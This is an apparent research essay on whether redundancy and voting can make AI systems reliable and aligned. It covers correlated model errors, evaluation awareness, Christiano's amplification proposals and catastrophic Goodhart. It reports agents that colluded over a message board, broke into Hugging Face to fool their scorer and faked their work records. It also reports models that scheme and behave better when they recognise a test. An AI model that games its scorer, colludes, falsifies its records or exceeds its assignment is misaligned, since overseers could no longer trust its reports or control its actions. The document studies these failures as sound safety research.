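The experiments support that conclusion only weakly. The open-ended safety questions have no agreed correct answer, so the team could measure scatter on them but not bias. The team also points out that a training objective can differ from what the developers intended, and they worry that this mismatch, where it exists, would dominate the error as models improve. Their tasks left little room for it. The evidence therefore comes from tasks whose intended result is easy to specify, whereas much of the concern about misalignment is about tasks where it is hard to specify. The models are also fairly old, since Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025.

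In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper emphasised its results selectively. RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that errors stayed as consistent or became more so as models grew. The paper's measure of incoherence also ignores the size of the total error. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model could not pursue harmful goals competently. A reader added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so perfect play could count as incoherent.

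Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, defended it but apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. He argued that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce the scatter in a model's errors on a fixed task, and that the link between scatter and task length is extremely robust. He would prefer RobertM's hypothetical model to one with mostly consistent errors, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and over time. Another member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the earlier abstract used "incoherence".

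Even the link with length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also objects that the variance term lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

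For a fault-tolerance theorem, variance's share of the error matters less than the amount of error left after averaging removes the variance. If a model's error is 0.10 and nine-tenths of that is variance, averaging cannot bring the error below 0.01. The theorem would need an upper limit on the remaining error, and the study does not give one.

An average can also hide a rare, consistent failure. Suppose a model gives scattered wrong answers 10% of the time, but on one question in 10,000 it does the same harmful thing on every attempt. The harmful behaviour makes up about a thousandth of all its errors, so it would hardly change the variance share. A random sample of 5,700 questions, the number that Hägele and colleagues took from MMLU, would have a 57% chance of including none of the questions that trigger it.

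### Errors that different models share

One model's systematic error might be absent from another model. If models from different companies had independent blind spots, comparing their answers would reduce bias, much as repetition reduces variance.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Among the 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong option on an average of 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among the 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33%. Nearly every pair was above the chance level.

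Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

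$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The observed agreement takes into account which wrong option each model favours and how strongly. Among popular models, the score rises with capability. The team also had nine models judge the answers of others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the team corrected for accuracy, so a judge is likely to approve mistakes that it shares with another model.

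Part of this agreement may come from the tests. When the official answer to a question is wrong, the test marks two models that answer correctly as making the same mistake, so better models will appear to err together more often. Forecasts avoid this problem because events settle the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier work that puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. However, two forecasters who always say 50% will have identical errors on every question, even if they have nothing else in common.

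Other results show that the amount of error sharing varies widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as judges within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by "fidelity deviation", which is not the same as a wrong answer. One group of models had a correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. Errors can therefore be nearly independent, but in the comparison of judges this came from pairing leading models with others that were less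 accurate on the same test.

Pairwise correlations are also not enough for a threshold theorem, which has to limit how often large sets fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured joint failures among 15 leading models. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and on 6 of 200 in a harder one, about 3% each time. If 15 models each erred independently on a fifth of the questions, all of them would fail together about three times in a hundred billion. A standard statistical model fitted to the measured pairwise correlations also predicted far fewer joint failures than occurred. For a joint failure rate of 3.3% to satisfy the bound $p^{15}$, $p$ has to be at least 0.80. This is the same kind of floor as in the common-cause example, but it comes from real data, and there were so few joint failures that a handful of errors in the answer key would lower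 it noticeably.

### Errors that depend on being observed

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In the dispute over the Hot Mess study, RobertM complained that the paper ignores "deceptive schemers", models that secretly pursue goals of their own. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That fits the definition of bias, but RobertM also argued, in the discussion below the post, that a schemer could look friendly while someone is measuring it, and then the bias would not appear in the data.

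Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training against this behaviour reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that this might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

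If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured error rate can be far too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model acts covertly 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of about 0.35%. In ordinary use, if the model never suspected a test, the rate would be 5%, about 14 times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Von Neumann worried that a component's error rate might depend on the time and on its previous inputs. An AI system's error rate may also depend on whether its input looks like a test.

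### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

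OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, and meant each to work alone. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, their main aim was to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

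These numbers allow a rough check on whether agents joined the attack independently. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them took part. If agents had joined independently at that rate, about 19 of the 533 that METR counts as already active on the board when the attack began would be expected to join. More than 90% of them did, or at least 480. The comparison exaggerates the board's influence, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so they were probably already more inclined to join. Even so, a failure rate averaged over all the agents would not have predicted how the 533 behaved.

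The agents shared a tendency to cheat, and they also coordinated. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the board's research to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. METR's report describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. The postselection theorem of Aliferis and colleagues holds only if faulty places cannot coordinate across the whole circuit, and the message board gave these agents a way to coordinate.

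The agents also adapted their errors to a check that they wrongly expected. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes that served as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would read the record of each agent's work and reject any code obtained improperly, so many of them looked for ways to falsify their records. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in this, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all small in scale. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and METR's understanding is that the codes alone would have been enough to pass.

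METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They examined only agents that had used the message board, so their data don't cover the tens of thousands of others, and it was not their task to determine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. A single incident also isn't enough to estimate a rate of coordinated failure. But it does show that separate copies can't be assumed to fail separately just because their developer intended to isolate them. These agents communicated through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

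## Can copies of an AI system correct one another's errors?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident used their contact with one another to cheat. Developers would rather have copies of a model catch one another's mistakes. This already works extremely well on some tasks, but the task has to break into small steps, each with a single right answer that the model usually finds.

### Voting on a million small steps

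Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 999 out of 1,000 moves right has practically no chance of getting them all right.

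Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The call receives a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the right answer has probability $p$ and that all the wrong answers coincide, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

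$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, this approaches 1 as $k$ grows. For a model that errs once in 1,000 moves, a lead of two votes gives the whole solution about a 35% chance of having no errors, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead allows a task about 1,000 times as long, so $k$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

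The method depends on keeping each step small. If a model errs on 1% of moves and each call has to make 1,000 moves, only about one call in 23,000 gets them all right. By the team's formula, a 90% chance of solving the puzzle would then cost more than ten thousand times as much as with one move per call.

The errors were not perfectly independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs of the model never erred on the same move. But over the full million, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, at least when the team kept very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers, which often came from confused reasoning, removed some of the excess. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

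The system could have failed if the model had done slightly worse on a single move. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one move, its average error rate would barely change, but the right answer would have a 23% chance of winning if a three-vote lead were required and less than a 2% chance if a ten-vote lead were required.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) states the requirement as a theorem about a chain of $n$ steps in which no later step undoes an error. The theorem assumes that at every step the right answer is more likely than each of at most $A$ wrong ones, by a margin of at least $\gamma$. A vote over on the order of $\gamma^{-2}\log(An/\delta)$ samples per step then keeps the chance of any error in the chain below $\delta$. This is a fault-tolerance theorem for language models, but its error model requires the margin to hold at every step, and testing a random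 sample of steps can't establish that.

The puzzle meets the theorem's other requirements. Every move is either right or wrong, and a sequence of right moves solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues tested only the execution of a known plan, and they left open how many important problems break into steps that a model can usually get right.

Voting also competes with other uses of the same computing power. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a vote among $N$ copies with a single copy that thinks $N$ times as long. In one worked example, a copy fails 16.1% of the time on the normal budget and 8% of the time with unlimited thinking. Voting cannot remove the failures that all copies share, so with many copies it is better than longer thinking in this example only if they share less than about half of their failures. Shared errors can also change how many votes a committee should require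 before it accepts an answer, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models.

A checker can replace the vote where answers are easier to check than to match. *Odds Law* (2026) presents a theorem about checkers as the problem-solving counterpart of von Neumann's threshold. A checker's quality is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to approve a right answer than a wrong one. A checker that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of 3, so each approval triples the odds that an answer is right. Ten approvals would multiply the odds by about 59,000, but only if the ten checks err independently.

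### Models trained on faulty hardware

Random faults in computer chips fit the theorems' assumptions much better than mistakes in reasoning do. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) simulates chips that save energy by running at voltages too low for perfect accuracy. Each chip checks its arithmetic after every four multiplications and discards all four results if the check fails. In the simulation, each block of four fails independently with probability $p$. The team trained thousands of language models at seventeen values of $p$ from 0 to 0.2, with new faults on every input.

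Ordinary models collapse under these faults, and at high fault rates they can get worse with more training data. Models that meet the faults during training learn to work around them. To measure how well these hardened models do this, McCourt and colleagues compared each one, with $N$ weights, to an ordinary model on perfect hardware that performs equally well, with $\eta$ weights. The ratio $\eta/N$ is the share of the hardened model that does useful work, and the rest protects against errors. As the hardened models grew, this share fell at first but rose again beyond a certain size. Plain repetition would have driven it towards zero, so the rise suggests that the models had learned something more like an efficient error-correcting code.

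McCourt and colleagues conjecture that there is a threshold $p_{\text{th}} > 0$ and a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\lim_{N,D\to\infty}\frac{\eta}{N} \ge c \quad\text{for every } p < p_{\text{th}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data. The experiments can't settle this. The largest models had just under a billion weights, and the results are compatible both with a useful share that levels off and with one that later collapses to zero. The team estimates that an extension to a hundred billion weights would take about 100 million hours of processor time, compared with 40,000 for the original study.

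This work can define a threshold because the simulation fixes the error model, and the chip's self-checks give a physical reason to believe that error model. But a fault here is a departure from what a perfect chip would compute with the same AI model, so an AI model with a harmful goal would run on such hardware just as reliably as a harmless one.

### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made what is probably the closest attempt to apply the fault-tolerance argument to alignment. His proposal was part of a plan for building a strong AI system from weak ones. In this plan, many copies of a weak, trustworthy agent work together on a question too hard for any one of them. Developers then train a faster agent to imitate the group, and copies of this new agent form the next group.

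Christiano called the group work "capability amplification", and it makes failures more common. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each bad with probability 1%, and one bad decision makes the whole answer bad, then almost 10% of answers are bad. If the new agent has this failure rate and the process repeats, about 63% of answers are bad after the second round and practically all of them after the third. He called a step that would lower the failure rate again between rounds "reliability amplification".

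The definition begins with a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Chance plays a part in which policy an agent follows, so Christiano works with a distribution $A$ over policies. $A$ is $\varepsilon$-close to benign if there is a distribution $B$, made up only of benign policies, such that

$$\max_S |A(S) - B(S)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of policies. One can think of $A$ as giving an aligned policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and an adversarial one with probability $\varepsilon$. The task is to build from $A$ a system that is $\delta$-close to benign, with $\delta$ far smaller than $\varepsilon$, and about as capable. The adversarial policy may do anything at all. Only its probability has a limit, much as an adversary in the quantum theorems controls whichever gates chance makes faulty.

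For a single decision, Christiano suggested drawing three agents from $A$. The agents talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If all three agents are aligned, the result is fine. If two or three are adversarial, the vote is lost, but the probability of this is only about $3\varepsilon^2$. Whether the scheme works therefore depends on the case of one adversarial agent and two aligned ones, which has a probability of about $3\varepsilon$.

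If the bad proposal wins in that case with probability $q$, the failure rate after the vote is roughly $3q\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$. A random choice among the three proposals gives $q = 1/3$ and no improvement, so the aligned agents have to recognise good proposals better than chance. The table starts from a failure rate of 1% and assumes that groups of three can themselves act as voters, with the same $q$ at every level.

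| Chance $q$ that the bad proposal wins | Failure rate after one vote | Agents needed to reach one failure in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0% | No number is enough |
| 1/10 | 0.32% | 4.8 million |
| 0 | 0.03% | 27 |

Christiano's best case is the last row, where two aligned agents always agree on a good action and the failure rate falls from $\varepsilon$ to $O(\varepsilon^2)$, as in a majority vote among three circuits. He expected something closer to the middle row, where each vote only divides the failure rate by a constant.

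### Why agents are harder to combine than circuits

Redundant circuits can vote because all the working ones give the same output, but agents facing an open-ended question may each give a different good answer. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and adding more agents can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. For this reason, he wrote that reliability amplification would be impossible if formalised as he had first stated it.

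Agreement is even harder when the agents must make a series of decisions. Suppose three agents each propose the first step of a project, each based on a different plan. Once the group takes one agent's step, it depends on that agent to carry out the rest of its plan, and if that agent later fails, the others can't take over. The agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

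The agents also need balanced abilities. Two aligned agents can resist an equally skilled adversary by choosing the better proposal, but a much smarter adversary could offer proposals whose flaws they cannot see. With three agents, the chance that at least one is adversarial is about $3\varepsilon$, so voting among three gives a clever adversary more opportunities than relying on one. Copies of the same model have roughly equal abilities, which helps, but they are likely to overlook the same flaws.

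Each agent also has less time to work on its own proposal, because it has to argue for it and criticise two others. Traditional redundancy triples the resources needed but doesn't change the individual computations, whereas redundancy among agents may also make each agent worse at the task. Christiano did not know whether the group could make up for this.

Reliability amplification therefore gives up some capability for reliability, and capability amplification does the reverse. Suppose that one round of capability amplification adds $\Delta'$ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by $R$ and subtracts $\Delta$ from capability. After $a$ rounds of the first and $b$ of the second, the system is better on both counts if

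$$a\Delta' > b\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad b\log R > a\log R'.$$

Some choice of $a$ and $b$ satisfies both exactly when

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

For example, suppose a capability round adds five units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a vote makes them a third as common. Three votes more than offset the increase in failures. If each vote reduces capability by one unit, there is a net gain of two units. If each vote reduces it by three, there is a net loss of four units, and no other mixture of rounds both increases capability and makes failures less common.

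In the best case the vote turns $\varepsilon$ into about $3\varepsilon^2$, so $R$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the condition holds for every small enough $\varepsilon$. If each capability round makes failures ten times as common and is followed by one vote, the failure rate falls overall when $3(10\varepsilon)^2 < \varepsilon$, that is, when $\varepsilon < 1/300$. This threshold is of the same kind as $1/A$ in the quantum proof. If a vote reduces capability by more than one round adds, the developer needs several rounds per vote, which lowers the threshold but keeps it above zero.

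Christiano considered the general condition quite plausible but far from certain. He also noted that the reliability of the humans and the training process limits how far the failure rate can fall, much as a single output component limited von Neumann's machine.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

A reader of the proposal objected that it assumes failure does not depend on the input. By Christiano's definition, a benign policy is benign on every input, so an agent that is $\varepsilon$-close to benign can fail only by chance, on any input. The reader asked where such failures would come from. If inputs can corrupt an agent, some of them should corrupt it nearly every time, and if no input can, it is unclear why the agent would ever fail. On an input that corrupts most copies, a vote makes failure more likely.

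It also matters where the chance in $A$ comes from. If the danger is that a training run produces a model with a harmful goal, then a thousand copies of one trained model together count as a single draw from $A$. A vote would need models from separate training runs. Models from different companies share errors, which suggests that even those draws would not be independent.

Christiano treated inputs that defeat every copy as a separate problem, called "security amplification". His later post *Universality and security amplification* explains the difference by imagining a team of copies of himself. The copies are normally corrigible, meaning honest, cooperative and willing to follow instructions. If each copy turns destructive by chance on one day in a million, a large team will rarely contain two destructive copies at once. But a clever argument that turns one copy destructive will do the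 same to every copy that sees it. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and security amplification tries to make attacks harder to find.

His method splits a question into parts so that no copy sees the whole. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each copy sees only one word of a sentence containing that phrase and answers other copies' questions about the word, the group can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase.

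To argue that splitting helps in general, Christiano needed a measure of how complicated a question is. He imagined a random procedure for producing questions, with probability $\mu(Q)$ of producing question $Q$, and defined the complexity as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

Half the time, the procedure generates a question, splits it into $N$ parts and outputs one of them at random. A part that occurs in many questions therefore comes up often and counts as simple. For instance, the date of an event might matter both to a question about the causes of the Great Depression and to one about the effects of the Spanish flu. With 16 parts per question, a part is simpler than the question it came from if that question's probability is less than 1/32 of the combined probability of all questions containing the part.

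If all questions below some level of complexity are safe, and the group can split every more complex question into parts below that level, an attack on the group has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one agent. A group made of groups would be harder still to attack. Christiano thought a team of testers could check about 100 million random questions, and he felt fairly safe assuming that many would contain no attack. He felt unsafe assuming the same of numbers like $10^{30}$, and he was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one.

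The argument also depends on a group of corrigible agents being corrigible as a whole, which Christiano lists as an open question. One copy might work out what the user wants while another works out which actions best serve those wants. Neither does anything wrong, but together they may form a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values and no longer takes correction. In the quantum proof, "good implies correct" rules out this kind of failure.

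Splitting tasks also loses abilities that depend on seeing the whole. People who translate by feel may be unable to translate a sentence if they see only one word at a time. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* raises a similar doubt about corrigibility. Christiano's approach relies on people's sense of what it means to help users and keep them in control, and people might be unable to apply this sense when they see only part of a task.

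### What became of the two proposals

Christiano wrote code for the three-agent vote in 2016. He later wrote in a note added to his account of security amplification that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that his method of splitting questions could not work on its own. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a critique of the wider plan. The critic could see no concrete setup in which all of the plan's parts would work at once. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei described their experiments with the plan, by then called iterated amplification, as preliminary.

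Interest in security amplification then faded. One reader searched the LessWrong forum and found only one passing mention of either it or the splitting method in three years. Another reader doubted that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents would necessarily behave well.

MAKER revives part of the idea, since each call receives only a small piece of the task. Meyerson and colleagues argue that this could make AI systems safer, because developers can audit small steps more easily and separate agents with narrow tasks have less opportunity to collude. Their experiment measured only whether the agents made correct moves in a puzzle that gave them no reason to do anything else, so it did not test this claim.

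### Repeated checks against a coordinating adversary

Even independent checkers can fail together if the party they are checking coordinates its answers. *Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorems with Applications to Security Amplification* (Chung, 2011) illustrates this with a game between a verifier and a prover who wants the verifier to accept. The verifier writes down a random bit, locks it in a box and hands the box to the prover. The prover does the same in return. The verifier then hands over its key, followed by the prover, and the verifier accepts if the two bits differ. A prover who can't open the box early can only guess, and wins half the time.

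Now the prover plays against two verifiers at once and must satisfy both. If it guessed separately against each, it would succeed a quarter of the time. But it can give each verifier the other's box, and later pass on the keys in the same way. Each verifier then compares its own bit with the other's, and both accept if the bits differ, which happens half the time. The second check adds no protection, even though both verifiers are honest and choose their bits independently.

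More repetitions do not always reduce the error. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed, as Chung describes, that for every number $n$ there is a protocol whose error stays essentially the same when it runs $n$ times in parallel. Pietrzak and Wikström found a single protocol whose error stays above a fixed constant for every $n$. Both results rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence of a secure digital version of the locked box.

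Running the games one after another solves the problem, because the first game is over before the second verifier locks its box. Parallel repetition also works for some restricted protocols. Chung proves that if the verifier sends only fresh random strings, $n$ parallel runs reduce an error of $\delta$ to $\delta^n$, apart from a negligible term, just as independent runs would. The box game falls outside this class because the verifier's second message is a key, which the prover could not have produced alone. Before multiplying the error rates of several simultaneous reviews of one AI system, a developer would likewise need a reason to think that the system can't use one review to pass another.

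*Simultaneous Secrecy and Reliability Amplification for a General Channel Model* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2016) shows how a threshold can appear once the class of errors is narrow enough. A sender wants a message to reach its receiver over an unreliable channel without an eavesdropper learning it. For the most general channels, no protocol can improve both reliability and secrecy. For a narrower class, and for some values of the parameters, both can improve if the eavesdropper fails more than $c$ times as often as the receiver. When only the sender transmits, any $c$ above 4 is enough and no $c$ below 2 is. If the receiver can reply, any $c$ above 1.5 is enough.

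## What does optimization do to a small error in the objective?

Voting and repeated checks try to stop errors from reaching the output. Optimization can do the reverse and seek errors out. Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want from an AI system, so they train it on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim. For any plan the system might choose,

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true value} + \text{error}.$$

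If the error is small on average, a plan picked at random will usually have a score close to its true value. But a plan can score high either because it is good or because its error is large, so searching for high scores also selects for large errors. This explains Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Searching through a thousand plans

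Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 plans. The proxy scores are exactly right for 999 of them, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining plan is disastrous, with a true value of −10, but its proxy score is 2. The average size of the error is therefore 12/1,000, or 0.012. The system examines some number of plans, drawn at random, and carries out the one with the highest score.

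| Plans examined | Chance of choosing the disaster | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.09 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.00 | −10 |

A little searching helps, because most high-scoring plans are good. More searching makes the disaster more likely and eventually certain. Anyone who watched only the proxy score would see it improve steadily down the table. The proxy is equally accurate in every row, so a developer can't use its average error to determine how much searching is safe.

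A random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such numbers almost always does. Scott Garrabrant, in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), used this effect of optimization to argue that AI alignment needs more mathematical precision than most practical problems do.

His second example concerns small errors in the objective. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, the result is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. This is because any number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than 0 is, and while ten draws include such a number only about 2% of the time, a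 million draws practically always do. A change of 0.002 in the objective therefore rarely affects the result of a weak search but almost always reverses the result of a strong one.

Garrabrant concluded that experiments are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, but that strong optimization can make the difference between 99.99% and 100% matter. He wanted an understanding of AI systems as thorough as the one engineers have of steam engines and rockets, but he did not demand certainty that a system is safe, which he called an impossibly high standard.

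### Heavy and light tails

Searching harder doesn't always end badly. Much depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr[X > x] = \infty \quad\text{for every } s > 0.$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a bell curve is.

For example, suppose the true value $V$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error $X$ is independent of $V$ and either follows the same bell curve or is heavy-tailed, with $\Pr[X > x] = 1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. For each case, the table gives the average true value of the plans whose proxy score $V + X$ reaches a given level.

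| Proxy score at least | Average true value, bell-curve error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With bell-curve errors, a very high score nearly always combines a high true value with a large error, so half of the gain in score is a gain in true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 nearly always comes from an ordinary plan with one enormous error. In that case, as scores increase, the average true value rises at first and then falls back to that of a random plan.

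*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected plans returns to its original level as the required score rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

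They were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To stop the language model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, they penalise it for moving away from the base model it started from. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For a trained model $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_0$, it is

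$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $x$ ranges over possible outputs. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus $\beta D$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty towards zero raises the true value without limit. But if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any distance $\epsilon$, however small, some model within $\epsilon$ of the base model has an average reward above $M$. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such models become no better than the base model in true value as the distance shrinks. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

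The proof makes very high rewards slightly more common. Take a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. Each such output adds more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr[X > t]}.$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the KL divergence needed to raise the average by a fixed amount shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ grows, because its logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. With the tail $1/x^3$ and a gain of 10, the divergence is about 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000. At a threshold of a million, it is about 0.0003, and only one output in 100,000 has to reach the threshold. The other outputs are the same as before, so the true value barely moves. For a reward that follows a bell curve, raising the average by ten standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50.

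These results show that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the distance from the base model would both keep growing, so the true value could grow too. Capping the reward also prevents this kind of failure, but it can introduce other errors. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward is capped at some maximum gain or loss, the system has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond those limits.

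To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also used an optimization method to search for texts that Starling would overrate. If Llama produced the best one 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A heavy-tailed reward would allow a much larger increase at the same divergence.

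This is mild reassurance about two small, old reward models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts. Measurements of the reward's tail suggest, but do not prove, that the error has a light tail.

Optimization can fail even when the error has a light tail if the error depends on the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice probably do. Suppose that $V$ again follows a bell curve, and that the error is zero except on plans with $V$ between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2. The error then averages zero at every level of true value and never has a heavy tail. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large errors, and the average true value of the selected plans falls back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman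 and Hilton, in which too much optimization against small reward models made the results worse.

### Catastrophic proxies that pass a test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to examine whether testing a proxy thoroughly enough could rule out every dangerous error. In the model, researchers accept an AI agent if its values agree closely enough with human values across possible states of the world, and the agent then optimizes the world with ever greater power. A proxy is catastrophic if optimizing it this way drives expected human value down to its minimum, whatever method of optimization the agent uses.

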